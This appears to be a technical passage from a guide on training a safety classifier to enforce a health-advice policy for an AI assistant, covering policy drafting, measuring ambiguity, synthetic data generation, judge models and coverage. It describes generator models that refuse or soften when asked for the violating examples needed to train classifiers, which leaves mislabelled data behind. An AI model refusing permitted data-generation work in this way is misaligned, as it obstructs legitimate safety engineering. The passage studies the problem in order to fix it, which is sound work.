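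This format suits the health rule better than Astroware's in one respect, because both of its lists describe replies. But it has no fields for shared words or likely confusions, so it gives a generator less help with examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden. IBM's own process generates examples for teaching an assistant how to reply. It uses the forbidden list to write questions designed to make an assistant break the policy and the allowed list to write proper answers, then discards answers that don't comply. A classifier that reads replies also needs examples of replies that break the policy.

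The IBM team tried the format on two small groups of colleagues. In the first trial, five people, including lawyers and engineers, debated 102 draft policies, and a sixth with authority in the organisation approved or rejected the results. They ended up with 80 policies. Many drafts overlapped or were duplicates, and the approver rejected some because the risk didn't need a policy in that setting. In the second trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy from scratch and had no trouble with the format, although they copied the file into Word to edit it. Both groups mostly ignored the fields meant for software, such as the type of error to report.

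IBM wrote a tool that looks for conflicts, such as one policy allowing what another forbids, because of the time spent on overlaps. A pharmacy chain could easily create such a conflict by adding a second policy that requires its assistant to explain how to use every product on sale, which would conflict with the health policy for products such as ibuprofen.

### Finding disagreements before generating examples

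Even a careful draft of the policy will mean different things to different people. The company can find these differences most easily by having several people label the same small batch of texts independently and checking where they disagree.

Labellers may disagree with the official labels because they misunderstood the task or because the policy is unclear. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes both. Some labellers marked safe replies as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, a misunderstanding that clearer instructions would fix. Others objected when a model changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly cover either case, so it needs to be changed.

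Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to measure how ambiguous a policy is. If *p* is the share of people who think the policy permits a text, the disagreement about that text is 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly, and the policy's score is the average over all the texts. The researchers ask each person both whether the policy permits the text and whether it prohibits it. A person who answers "no" to both counts as half a vote for each side, so the score also rises when the policy doesn't address a case.

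Suppose ten people apply the draft health policy to five replies, with one vote each:

| Reply | Votes for "violating" | Disagreement | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop the tablets for three days and see how you feel." | 10 | 0 | None |
| "How long have you had the headache?" | 2 | 0.64 | Allow questions |
| "A pharmacist could answer that." | 5 | 1 | Allow referrals that don't say how urgent the problem is |
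| "The leaflet says two tablets a day." | 6 | 0.96 | Allow quotation from a leaflet, but not "so take two" |
| "Many people find that a warm bath helps." | 7 | 0.84 | Forbid it when the user has described a complaint |

The average is 0.69. That figure means little by itself, because it depends on the choice of replies and people, but the company can use it to compare two drafts. It should compare them on a fresh batch of replies, since it wrote the second draft with the first batch in mind. A majority vote also doesn't establish who is right, so the company could still choose to allow the remark about the bath, even though seven people out of ten wanted to forbid it.

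Language models can help find the cases worth discussing. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree more on texts that people also disagree on, which suggests that the text or the rule is ambiguous. It recommends running several models first and having people review the texts on which the models disagree.

Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy while keeping its meaning, used a single tool to label the same texts under both versions, and read only the texts whose labels differed. They then clarified the original and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. For the health rule, the rewording might change "what to do about their own health" to "how to manage their medical condition". "Try to get more sleep" could then be a violation under the first version and allowed under the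 second, which would show that the policy has to specify whether general wellbeing counts as health. If the tool makes the same mistake under both versions, however, the labels match and nobody checks the text.

Clearer wording seems to help. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had a panel of language models judge whether 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations complied with written rules. The models agreed significantly more often after the researchers revised the ambiguous rules. Instructions on how to interpret a rule also improved agreement. The health policy could include one, such as "If the sentence would fit in a textbook, treat it as a fact."

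The researchers compare this with the law, where courts and agencies gradually settle what a vague statute means. A trained classifier has no such process between retrainings.

Models are a poor substitute for the human trial, though. Dong and colleagues compared disagreement among simulated raters with disagreement among real people for 20 university policies on free speech. The rank correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both put the policies in the same order. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is worked much worse. On a set of policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the model's ratings put them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. A company therefore learns very little by asking a chatbot whether its health policy is clear, and would learn more by spending an afternoon going through 50 sample replies with a few colleagues.

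Some cases will remain unclear however long the policy gets. When Astroware reviewed 1,420 test prompts on which its classifier and the official label disagreed, it could not settle 41 using its policy, even though the policy had 2,940 subcategories. The company with the health rule can pick a label for such cases and record the decision, or keep them out of the training set.

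## Generating labelled examples and checking their labels

Once the policy is drafted, the company can start producing training examples for the health rule. Each example needs a text and a label, and either can come first. The company can choose a label, such as "violating", and ask the generator for a reply that fits it. Or it can have a model answer various health questions, then have a judge model label the replies.

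### Choosing the label before or after the text

Developers who choose the label before generating each text can control the mix, for instance 500 violating replies and 500 allowed ones. The main danger is that a text won't fit its label. For example, a developer might ask for a violating reply that tells a user to keep taking blood pressure tablets, and the generator might write "Blood pressure tablets work only while a person takes them." This reply is allowed because it states a fact without telling the user what to do, but it goes into the training set marked "violating".

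When the text is generated first and a judge model labels it afterwards, the text can't fail to match an intended label, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the judge model. Its mistakes will probably cluster among the borderline replies, where the classifier most needs correct labels. The developer also can't control how many examples get each label. A cautious model might answer 1,000 health questions and give advice in only 50 of them.

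Two academic teams developed the label-first method at about the same time. In *ZEROGEN*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022) picked "positive" or "negative" at random and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue a prompt such as "The movie review in positive sentiment is:". They then trained a small model with 66 million weights on 200,000 generated reviews, and it classified 84.3% of real film reviews correctly. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 80.6% when the team prompted it to classify the same reviews directly. Later, on health advice, a classifier trained on GPT-5-mini's examples also did better than GPT-5-mini itself.

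Ye and colleagues also used a classifier trained on real reviews to check the labels of the generated ones. The classifier agreed with 99.7% of the labels when GPT-2 always chose the most likely next word, but with only 82.5% when GPT-2 could also choose less likely words. However, the reviews with more accurate labels were so repetitive that they made a worse training set. The small model scored 74.4% after training on them and 83.4% after training on the more varied reviews.

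Meng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Training Data with Language Models*, dealt with wrong labels by producing far more texts than they needed, for example ten times as many. Their generator started from "Rating: 5.0" or "Rating: 1.0", and they kept the texts with the highest score *r*:

*r* = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the generator gave to each token. Dividing by *n* keeps short texts from ranking highest just because they are short. During training, the team also ignored examples whose label disagreed with the classifier's averaged predictions. The classifier, trained without any hand-labelled texts, correctly classified 92.8% of sentences from film reviews.

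But likelihood is a poor test for the health rule, because "Drink plenty of fluids" is likely in a reply about flu whichever label the prompt specifies. Newer pipelines mostly check labels with a judge model that is given the policy.

### Three current pipelines

Anthropic chooses each label before a language model writes the text. The model writes queries that span the categories of the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless outputs for each query. Each output takes its label from the instruction that produced it. A prompted model removes any refusals. For the health rule, the category on changing medicines might lead to the query "My blood pressure has been normal for months. Do I still need the tablets?" The generator would then write a harmful reply, such as "You can come off them now," and a harmless one, such as "The tablets lower the pressure only while a person takes them."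 Anthropic withholds some details for security, but its published steps don't include a general check of every label against the constitution.

Nandwana and colleagues put the label last when they built Roblox Guard 1.0, which Roblox has published along with its test set. This classifier reads a policy with each text, but the same procedure could produce examples for a classifier trained on one policy. It has three steps:

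1. A small DeepSeek model reads the policy document and writes prompts meant to draw out violations.
2. Three other models, from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, reply to the prompts.
3. Two larger models act as judges, reading the policy and labelling each exchange.

This produced about 174,000 examples, to which the team added some 210,000 from public datasets. The judges marked 45% of the exchanges as violating when Llama had written the reply, compared with 74% for Mistral and 77% for Qwen. A developer who labels examples after generating them therefore has to count how many have each label before training, and may need to generate more of whichever kind is short.

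Mazza and Levi combine a target label with a judge. Their algorithm, BARRED, repeats the following steps until it has 1,000 examples:

1. The program draws a label at random, with equal chances for each, and a feature that the text should have, such as a list of symptoms.
2. The generator writes a text that fits both and explains why the label is right. The prompt asks for a difficult borderline case.
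3. Judge models debate whether the text deserves the label.
4. If they accept it, the text joins the training set.
5. If they don't, the generator reads their objections and rewrites the text for the same label.
6. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program discards the text and starts again with a new draw.

Asking for borderline cases makes wrong labels more common. For the part of its training data that imitates attacks, Anthropic recommends checking that the benign queries are not borderline, because borderline ones add noise. Borderline examples are worth having if the judge can label them correctly, but a developer without a reliable judge is safer with clear ones.

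### Generators that refuse or soften

Most commercial language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so a generator can refuse to write the violating examples that the classifier needs. Suppose the company asks for 500 violating replies and the generator refuses a tenth of the time. The training set then contains 50 refusals such as "I can't advise you on medicines, but a pharmacist could answer that," all labelled "violating". The classifier would learn to flag replies that the company wants its assistant to give.

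Softened replies are harder to spot than refusals. A generator asked for a violating example that tells a user to stop a medicine might instead write "You could ask your doctor about stopping the tablets." The draft policy allows referrals that don't say how urgent the problem is, so this text should probably be labelled as allowed. Because it mentions stopping tablets, a hurried reader could easily leave it among the violations.

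Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM report that, for some risks, openly available models could not easily write violations. The team's older pipeline didn't check the generated texts against the policy, so safe ones entered the data unnoticed. The newer pipeline checks each generated request with Granite Guardian, IBM's own classifier, and keeps only those that break the policy, which makes a shortage of violations obvious. When violations ran short, the team added more sample violations to the generator's prompt. They give no figures for how often this happened or how much the extra samples helped.

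Some laboratories avoid most refusals by using a model that was never trained to refuse. Anthropic generates its data with what it calls a helpful-only model, trained to be useful but not to avoid harmful content. It still sometimes refuses or goes off topic, and Anthropic calls filtering out these texts "crucial". Roblox instead used a public version of Qwen that someone had modified to remove refusals, which may be why its exchanges contained the highest share of violations.

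The company with the health rule can probably use an ordinary model, since chatbots readily give health advice. It would still need to remove refusals and look for softened replies. It should also read the model's licence before generating anything because, as Baracaldo and colleagues point out, many licences forbid using a model's outputs to train other models.

### Rejecting and rewriting an example

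Mazza and Levi check labels with a debate in which one model always argues for the target label. Two judges assess the text independently. If they don't both agree with the label, each judge reads the other arguments and answers again. The text passes if both judges accept the label in either round.

One judge is instructed to catch as many violations as possible, and the other to flag only clear ones. An example marked "allowed" therefore has to satisfy the first judge, while one marked "violating" has to satisfy the second. The second-round prompt warns the judges not to change their verdicts automatically. This matters because an advocate that never concedes could also persuade them to accept a wrong label.

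Here is how an invented example for the health rule might go through the process:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Draw | The label is "allowed", and the text should concern a side effect of a medicine. |
| First draft | A user who has been constipated since starting codeine asks if that is normal. The reply is "Yes, codeine slows the gut. Most people find that extra fibre sorts it out." |
| Judge looking for violations | Violating, because the user has a complaint and the reply suggests a remedy. |
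| Strict judge | Allowed, because the reply only reports what most people find. |
| After another round | Both judges keep their answers, so the draft fails. |
| Rewritten reply | "Yes, codeine slows the gut, and constipation is one of its most common side effects." |
| New verdict | Both judges answer "allowed", and the example joins the training set. |

The rejection was correct, because the company's staff had decided to forbid such remedies when the user has described a complaint. The judges could apply that decision only because they saw the user's message along with the reply. Once a person has confirmed that the failed draft breaks the policy, the company can keep it as a violating example.

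Real runs of BARRED include similar corrections. For the rule against disclosing employees' locations, the generator had to write a conversation in which the assistant disclosed none, but it wrote one in which the assistant listed the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges objected in both rounds. In the rewritten version, the assistant declined to share the technicians' locations and gave the coordinates of service centres instead. In another case, a research plan relied on a tool that wasn't on its permitted list. One judge missed this at first but changed its answer in the second round.

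The process can also reject a good example. In one case, the generator was asked for an answer about conjunctivitis that contained no health advice. It described the symptoms of the bacterial form, the viral form and the form found in newborns. One judge objected in both rounds that this information could influence health decisions. The rewritten answer only named the three forms and the part of the eye they affect. The original was a valid example of allowed content under the draft health policy, and probably a more useful one. If many such texts lose their detail, the classifier may flag ordinary descriptions of an illness.

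A second round does not always bring the judges closer. In a dialogue about betting, the two judges disagreed, then swapped positions after reading the arguments, so they still disagreed. In over 30% of 1,350 debates about research plans, the judges did not both immediately agree with the target label. If that run produced the usual 1,000 examples, about 350 of the debates ended in rejection.

### How much the debate improved the classifier

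Mazza and Levi also trained classifiers on examples that had not gone through the debate. One set contained the generator's first drafts, and another contained drafts that a single model had written, criticised and revised. The table gives the share of test texts that each classifier got right.

| Check on the training examples | Human-labelled test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and rewriting | 0.85 | 0.99 |
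| None | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Self-correction | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The paper doesn't name the task or the model behind these figures, and none of its main results matches the first row exactly. The closest is Qwen2.5-14B on health advice, with 0.85 and 0.98. The same model on the privacy rule is almost as close, with 0.85 and 0.97.

The lower scores are close to chance. Mazza and Levi balanced the labels in their test sets, so guessing would score about 0.50. On health advice, which has 200 human-labelled texts, the classifier trained on first drafts got 116 right and the one trained on self-corrected examples got 106. Guessing would get between 86 and 114 right about 95% of the time, so the first result is barely better than guessing and the second is not distinguishable from it. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.60 on health advice without any training, so training it on the unchecked examples may not have helped.

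Mazza and Levi suggest that self-correction did worse than no check because a model working alone tends to confirm its first judgment. That may be true, but a gap of 0.05 is ten texts out of 200, which is too small to establish that self-correction did any harm.

The gap between 0.58 and 0.85 is much too large to be luck. It shows that unchecked examples can be nearly worthless, at least when they are meant to be borderline cases. But the experiment doesn't establish that a debate is necessary, because the full method added two judges with different instructions, an advocate, a second round and rewriting all at once. The paper doesn't test the obvious cheaper alternative, a single judge that discards the examples that fail its check. A company could reasonably try that first and add a second judge if too many wrong labels get through.

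### Starting from allowed texts only

A generator may need less checking if it starts from a real text and makes one specific change. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) tried something similar at Meta with misleading advertisements, where the linked page doesn't deliver what the advertisement promises. One model writes summaries of the advertisement and the linked page, and another uses them to decide whether the advertisement is misleading.

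Working from summaries makes it easy to invent violations. Altering a real video to break a policy is difficult, but a model can rewrite a few sentences about the linked page so that they contradict the offer. The model also writes harmless variations and borderline cases, and it labels all the examples itself. Each real advertisement yields four to six additional examples.

The researchers then trained a version that saw no real misleading advertisements at all. They tested it on about 2,000 advertisements whose labels experts had corrected:

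| Training | F1, misleading | F1, honest |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted model | 91.8% | 64.1% |
| Real honest advertisements and generated violations | 93.6% | 78.2% |
| Real examples of both kinds and generated ones | 93.7% | 79.3% |

The paper emphasises the first column of scores, where the lack of real violations made almost no difference. But the prompted model had already reached 91.8% there, so the score had little room to improve with or without them. The scores for honest advertisements are better evidence, and on those the version without real violations still achieved 93% of the improvement. Some of that improvement came from retraining the summarising model over three rounds, since the score was only 74.3% after the first round. The study covers a single task on Meta's internal data.

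The company could apply the idea to its health rule by taking allowed replies from its assistant's records and having a model add advice to them. "Ibuprofen can irritate an empty stomach" might become "Ibuprofen can irritate an empty stomach, so have it after dinner." Someone would first have to check that the original replies are allowed, because some may already contain advice.

### Measuring the judge against people

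A judge model also makes mistakes, and measuring how many requires comparing its labels with those of people who know the policy. Nandwana and colleagues tested GPT-4o on texts labelled by human experts and found a true-positive rate of 90.4%, a false-positive rate of 9.3% and an F1 of 85.6%. At those error rates, a judge labelling 500 violating and 500 allowed replies would get roughly one label in ten wrong, missing 48 violations and marking 47 allowed replies as violating.

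However, Mistral Small and DeepSeek-R1, not GPT-4o, labelled the training data. The team compared these two models with GPT-4o, but the paper gives no figures for how well they agreed with the experts directly. They could match GPT-4o closely and still repeat its errors.

Training on imperfect labels can still improve a classifier a lot. When Nandwana and colleagues left out all the generated examples, F1 on Roblox's own test fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. People wrote the prompts for that test, and at least two of three experts had to agree on each label, so the higher score doesn't just reflect agreement with a judge model. Most of the drop probably occurred because the public datasets hardly cover some of Roblox's categories.

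For the health rule, the company could begin with the 50 or so replies that its staff discussed while drafting the policy. These are enough to identify a bad judge but too few to estimate accuracy precisely. A judge that gets 45 of the 50 right could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 78% and 97%. If it gets 180 out of 200 right, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%. The company should measure missed violations and false alarms separately, because a judge that rarely misses advice may still mark many plain facts as violations.

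*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a log of every example that the judge rejected or rewrote. If examples meant to be allowed under one part of the policy keep turning out to be violations, Astroware treats this as a sign of a fault in the policy or the generator's prompt. In the health policy, a high failure rate for "advice attributed to someone else" might mean that the category needs a clearer definition.

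### Checking translated examples

An assistant that answers in many languages needs examples in those languages, and translating them can introduce wrong labels. Astroware translated its English examples with several large language models, which sometimes refused. A simple filter that looked for English refusal phrases missed a refusal in Swahili, which stayed in the data labelled as harmless.

The replacement filter compares texts by meaning, using a model that converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even in different languages. The filter compares each translation with 16 typical refusals and drops it if its similarity to any of them exceeds 0.72. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that real refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and proper translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the threshold lies in a wide gap between the two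 groups.

Another filter catches translations that repeat the same words over and over, a fault that affected more than a quarter of one model's Yoruba output. It drops a text if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct or if any pair of words occurs four or more times. It is not applied to texts of under eight words, where these counts are not very informative.

A language model also compares the translation of each harmful example with the English original, and rejects translations that soften the request or reduce it to a summary. The health rule would need the same check, because a cautious translator could turn "Stop the tablets for three days" into "You could ask about stopping the tablets", which would make the label wrong. Astroware doesn't run this check on harmless examples, on the grounds that a softened harmless text is still harmless.

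This check failed in Amharic. In a trial with 30 translations of harmful examples, the checking model rejected 29, although they had passed the refusal filter and a manual review found them accurate. If Astroware had relied on the check, it would have discarded nearly all its harmful examples in Amharic while keeping the harmless ones. Astroware turned the check off for Amharic and other languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Yoruba, and relied on the filters for refusals and loops, so softened translations in these languages can get through.

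Thirty translations are a small sample, but the 29 wrong rejections show that a judge that is accurate in English may not be accurate in other languages. A company that wants its health classifier to work in Amharic needs an Amharic speaker to label some replies and compare those labels with the judge's.

Refusals also change the balance between the labels. Astroware typically lost between 5% and 20% of its harmful examples in each language to refusals, and more in languages with little training data. If a company translates 500 violating and 500 allowed replies and loses a fifth of the violating ones, it has only 400 violating replies left and should generate replacements.

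### When the generator and the judge misread the policy in the same way

All these checks depend on the judge catching the generator's mistakes. Two judges are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts have the wrong label and each judge misses 10% of these. Both judges will miss only 1%, or two drafts, if their mistakes are unrelated, but they will miss 20 if their mistakes are identical, the same number as with a single judge.

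Mazza and Levi used GPT-5-mini for the generator and both judges, so the judges relied on the same understanding of the policy even though their instructions differed. For example, the draft health policy forbids replying "Rest and drink plenty of water" to someone with flu. A model that treats this remark as harmless might add it to a reply meant to be allowed, and both judges could then accept it for the same reason. Without a disagreement to trigger a rewrite, the classifier would learn that everyday health advice is allowed.

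The results for health advice are weak evidence of a shared reading. GPT-5-mini was right on 94% of the generated texts but only 73% of the human-labelled ones, and this may be because the labels on the generated texts reflected its own idea of health advice. However, a person had verified those labels, and every other untrained model also did better on the generated texts, by 6 to 18 percentage points. Most of GPT-5-mini's 21-point gap could be due to the generated texts being easier.

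Using a judge from a different developer should help, although models from different companies may have learned similar tendencies. The models in a pipeline can also be more closely related than they look. For example, Roblox generated its prompts with a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which was also one of the judges. The replies came from other models, though.

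A person who reads a random sample of the accepted examples may also miss a shared misreading. If the error about rest and water affects 10 of 1,000 examples, a random sample of 100 has about a 35% chance of containing none of the 10. Taking a few examples from every category of the policy makes the sample more likely to include one.

Testing the judge before generating any examples is more efficient. The company already has a list of awkward replies with labels its staff agreed on, and it can add some common advice about rest, fluids and sleep. If the judge marks "Rest and drink plenty of water" as allowed, the company can add that sentence to the policy as an example of a violation and rerun the test.

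## Covering the range of cases the policy describes

A training set can leave out whole kinds of violation even if every example is labeled correctly. If the company with the health rule asks a generator 500 times for a reply that breaks it, most of the replies will probably recommend rest, fluids or a painkiller. Few will attribute the advice to someone else, as in "Most doctors would tell you to halve it," and perhaps none will tell a parent what dose of a medicine to give a child. A classifier trained on those replies could easily miss both kinds of violation.

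### Why a generator keeps writing the same things

This narrow range comes from mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers five separate requests for a coffee joke with the same pun. They trace much of the problem to the human ratings that companies use to train models after initial training on text. Raters tend to like answers that sound familiar. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores, the answer with more predictable wording tended to score higher for overall helpfulness.

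Training on such ratings exaggerates the preference. When several answers are equally good, *Verbalized Sampling* derives this relation between an answer's probability before and after the training:

probability after ∝ (probability before)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' taste for familiar text, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If α is above zero, γ is above 1, so likely answers become likelier and unlikely ones become rarer. Suppose γ is 3, and treat each kind of violation in the draft health policy as a single possible answer:

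| Kind of violation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment at home | 40% | 64% |
| Changing medicines | 30% | 27% |
| Whether to wait or seek care | 20% | 8% |
| Advice attributed to someone else | 10% | 1% |

These percentages are invented, but they show how a kind that was merely uncommon can almost disappear.

Repeating the prompt mostly produces more examples of the common kinds. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for making models' outputs more varied, describes repeated samples that follow the same paths. It also notes that the loss of variety can come from the training data and the model's weights, not only from the settings that control how the model picks each word. Increasing the randomness is therefore a partial solution at best, and Ye and colleagues found that it made wrong labels more common.

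### How many draws a rare kind needs

If a generator produces some kind of violation with probability *p* on each independent draw, the chance that *n* draws contain none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose that advice about a child's medicine turns up once in 1,000 draws. The chance that 1,000 examples include none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,995 draws. The numbers get worse quickly for rarer kinds:

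| How often the kind appears | Chance that 1,000 draws contain none | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 299,572 |

If the policy describes ten kinds of content that each appear once in 1,000 generated examples, a set of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including all ten. One example of a kind is also rarely enough for a classifier to learn from. Collecting 20 examples of just one of these kinds would require generating 20,000 on average, and the company would have to discard most of the rest as repeats.

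A quota removes the problem for every kind of violation that the company can name. The company lists 25 kinds and asks for 20 examples of each, instead of asking 500 times for any violation. It then gets 20 examples about children's medicines, however rarely the generator would have chosen that subject by itself. The draft health policy covers children in its definition but has no separate entry for them, so the company would have to add one.

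The judge model should also check that each text belongs to the kind requested. A generator prompted for advice attributed to someone else might write "Halve the dose," which gives the advice directly. That text violates the policy, so it passes a check of its label, but the dataset ends up with one fewer example of attributed advice than planned.

Quotas don't help with kinds of cases that nobody listed. Suppose a user writes that they plan to skip tonight's tablet, and the assistant replies, "Sounds like a sensible plan." The company would probably want to stop this, but none of the draft's categories mentions approving a decision the user has already made. A generator asked for replies about changing medicines is unlikely to produce such a reply. *HaloGuard 1.0* likewise acknowledges that its coverage can only be as complete as its list of subcategories.

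Mode collapse also occurs within each quota. For example, all 20 replies about stopping a medicine might concern blood pressure tablets and begin with "You can stop."

### Splitting the task into dimensions and values

Mazza and Levi have a language model write most of the list. Before generating any examples, their BARRED algorithm gives the model the task description and some unlabelled sample texts. The model proposes dimensions, which are differences between texts that affect the label, and the algorithm removes near-duplicates. For each remaining dimension, the model lists all the reasonable values it can and marks whether each could occur in violating texts, allowed texts or both.

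In the health-advice task, one value was that the assistant lists the typical symptoms of a condition or the body parts it affects. In the task about repeated messages, one was that the user replaces a word with its opposite, so that two almost identical questions mean different things. For the company's health rule, the list might begin like this:

| Dimension | Some possible values |
|---|---|
| Subject of the advice | Starting a medicine, stopping one, seeing a doctor, diet |
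| How openly the reply gives it | An order, a suggestion, "in your place", what most doctors say, approval of the user's own plan |
| Where it appears | The first sentence, the middle of a long explanation, the last line |
| Whose health it concerns | The user's, a child's, an elderly parent's |

The second row includes the approving reply that was missing from the company's own categories. Thinking about how a reply can give advice brings up cases that a list of medical subjects doesn't. But a model may also leave out such a value. Mazza and Levi used GPT-5-mini both to list the values and to write the examples, so any value it left off the list was probably missing from the examples too.

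For each example, BARRED picks a dimension at random and then one of its values. With four dimensions of five values each, 1,000 examples contain about 50 for each value, half of which violate the policy.

BARRED doesn't combine values from different dimensions. An example generated for the value "the last line" can contain any sort of advice, and the generator will tend to produce one of its usual sorts. The training set would then have examples with advice in the last line and examples with advice about a child's medicine, but perhaps no example with both.

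### Asking for several answers at once

BARRED gets its values with a technique from *Verbalized Sampling*, which asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. Asking for several answers adds variety because a model gives the most typical response to a prompt, and a typical list of five jokes rarely contains the same joke five times. Zhang and colleagues argue that also asking for probabilities brings the answers closer to the range the model learned in its initial training. A developer can also ask only for answers with a probability below a limit, such as 1%. In the paper's tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits gave more varied texts.

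Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those requested one at a time. People also rated the texts as more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 when the model wrote one per prompt, 2.93 when it wrote plain lists and 3.01 when it added probabilities to the lists. Nearly all of that gain came from the list. For poems, the probabilities mattered more, with scores of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

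An experiment with maths questions is closer to training a classifier. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write competition questions using several methods, with 1,000 questions from each. They had another model write the solutions, then trained small models on the questions and solutions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on three maths tests.

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
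|---|---|---|
| No training on them | 27.2 | 40.7 |
| One at a time | 26.1 | 34.5 |
| In plain lists | 30.5 | 42.1 |
| In lists with probabilities | 32.7 | 45.5 |

Both models did worse after training on questions written one at a time than with no training. The same number of questions helped when they were written in lists. Including probabilities brought a less consistent extra benefit. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions, the added gain was only 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3 for Qwen3-4B.

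*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities. It asked models simple questions with many possible answers and measured how much of the range they covered. With 100 answers and the paper's usual prompt, GPT-4o's coverage fell from 92.8% to 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities, while a small Llama model's rose slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. The original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling* did worse than the plain request with both models.

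A company generating health replies can therefore start with plain lists of about five replies and try adding probabilities if they still look alike. Very long lists may lower quality, as Zhang and colleagues noticed when they asked for too many answers in one call.

### Crossing each subcategory with different forms

Developers used recipes to generate varied examples before BARRED. Mazza and Levi cite AART, a 2023 method by Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues that generated test prompts for AI applications from recipes with adjustable parameters. A recipe for the health rule might be "a reply about [medicine] to [kind of user] in [tone]".

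Astroware fills in its recipe systematically. The policy in *HaloGuard 1.0* gives each subcategory three axes that describe the form of a text and have nothing to do with its subject:

| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Direct request, role-play, hypothetical |
| Depth | Overview, step by step, technical detail |
| Format | Prose, list, question and answer |

The three axes have three values each, which gives 27 cells, so the generator writes about the same subject in up to 27 forms. The risk tier limits which cells are used. A forbidden subcategory in the critical tier uses all 27, but an allowed subcategory in a sensitive area may be limited to direct requests and overviews, which leaves at most three. Because the cells are explicit, Astroware can count the examples in each and generate more where there are too few.

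The grid grows quickly. A full grid for all 2,940 subcategories would have 79,380 cells. Astroware's training and evaluation data contain about 470,000 English texts, or roughly six per cell. That is workable, but a small project has far fewer examples. If the company with the health rule has 25 forbidden subcategories and 500 violating examples, a full grid has 675 cells, and at least 175 would stay empty.

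A smaller selection can still cover every *pair* of values. With three axes of three values each, nine cells are enough if no pair repeats, because each cell contains three of the 27 pairs. Twenty-five subcategories then need 225 examples at one per cell, and the company has room for two per cell. This selection omits most combinations of all three values, which probably matter less than the pairs.

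The health rule also needs different axes, since it applies to replies. Reasonable choices would be how openly the reply gives advice, where the advice appears, and whether the reply is prose or a list. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no test of the grid by itself, so the reason to use a grid is the arithmetic above, not a measured improvement.

### Rewording, translating and reformatting examples

Augmentation makes new examples from existing ones. Anthropic translates and paraphrases its synthetic texts, varies the instructions that accompany them, and combines several of these changes, which it calls transformations. In a test that used only a quarter of the training data, classifiers trained with more transformations generally had higher true-positive rates at fixed false-positive limits. In a separate test, a larger training set also improved the classifiers substantially.

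Anthropic measured both effects on attempts to get around its safeguards, in which people deliberately disguise their wording. An assistant answering ordinary health questions doesn't disguise its advice, so the gain there is likely to be smaller. Translation is an exception if the assistant answers in several languages.

Paraphrasing an example can change its label. "Stop the tablets for three days and see how you feel" might become "Some people stop for three days and see how they feel," which a labeller could reasonably call a fact. Anthropic had a similar worry about altered prompts in its tests, so it compared a model's answer to each one with the answer to the original, and dropped the altered prompt if the answers had too little in common. That doesn't work for a reply, which has no answer to compare, so the company would need its judge model to check each paraphrase against the policy.

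Changes of format are safer because an ordinary program can make them without changing the words. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists wrappers such as tables, code blocks and markdown, along with changes to spacing and capitals. Astroware applies the same changes to harmful and harmless texts so that the classifier can't infer the label from the format. It handles languages the same way, since a classifier can mistake a language that appears mostly under one label for evidence of that label.

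Augmentation adds very little to the range of cases. Rewriting 100 replies ten ways each produces 1,000 texts, but they still describe only 100 situations. If none of those situations involves a child, none of the paraphrases will either. It makes sense to fill the gaps in the list of cases before varying the wording.

### Making generated text resemble real messages

Generated messages also tend to be too clean. A real user might type "bp tabs making me dizzy can i just stop", while a generator writes "I have been experiencing dizziness since starting my blood pressure medication. Should I discontinue it?" *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a classifier trained on such uniform, explicit text learns the generator's writing patterns rather than the policy.

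Those habits can be strong enough for another model to detect. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for detecting harmful text. In the first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, by far the best result, but a related Mistral model had written the synthetic ones. After a model from a different family paraphrased those synthetic prompts, the score dropped to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. Only about a third of the harmful prompts were paraphrased, so the drop on that third was probably closer to nine points.

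This happened in a test set, but it suggests using more than one generator for training examples, or having a second model reword the first one's texts, so that a single model's habits don't appear in all the examples.

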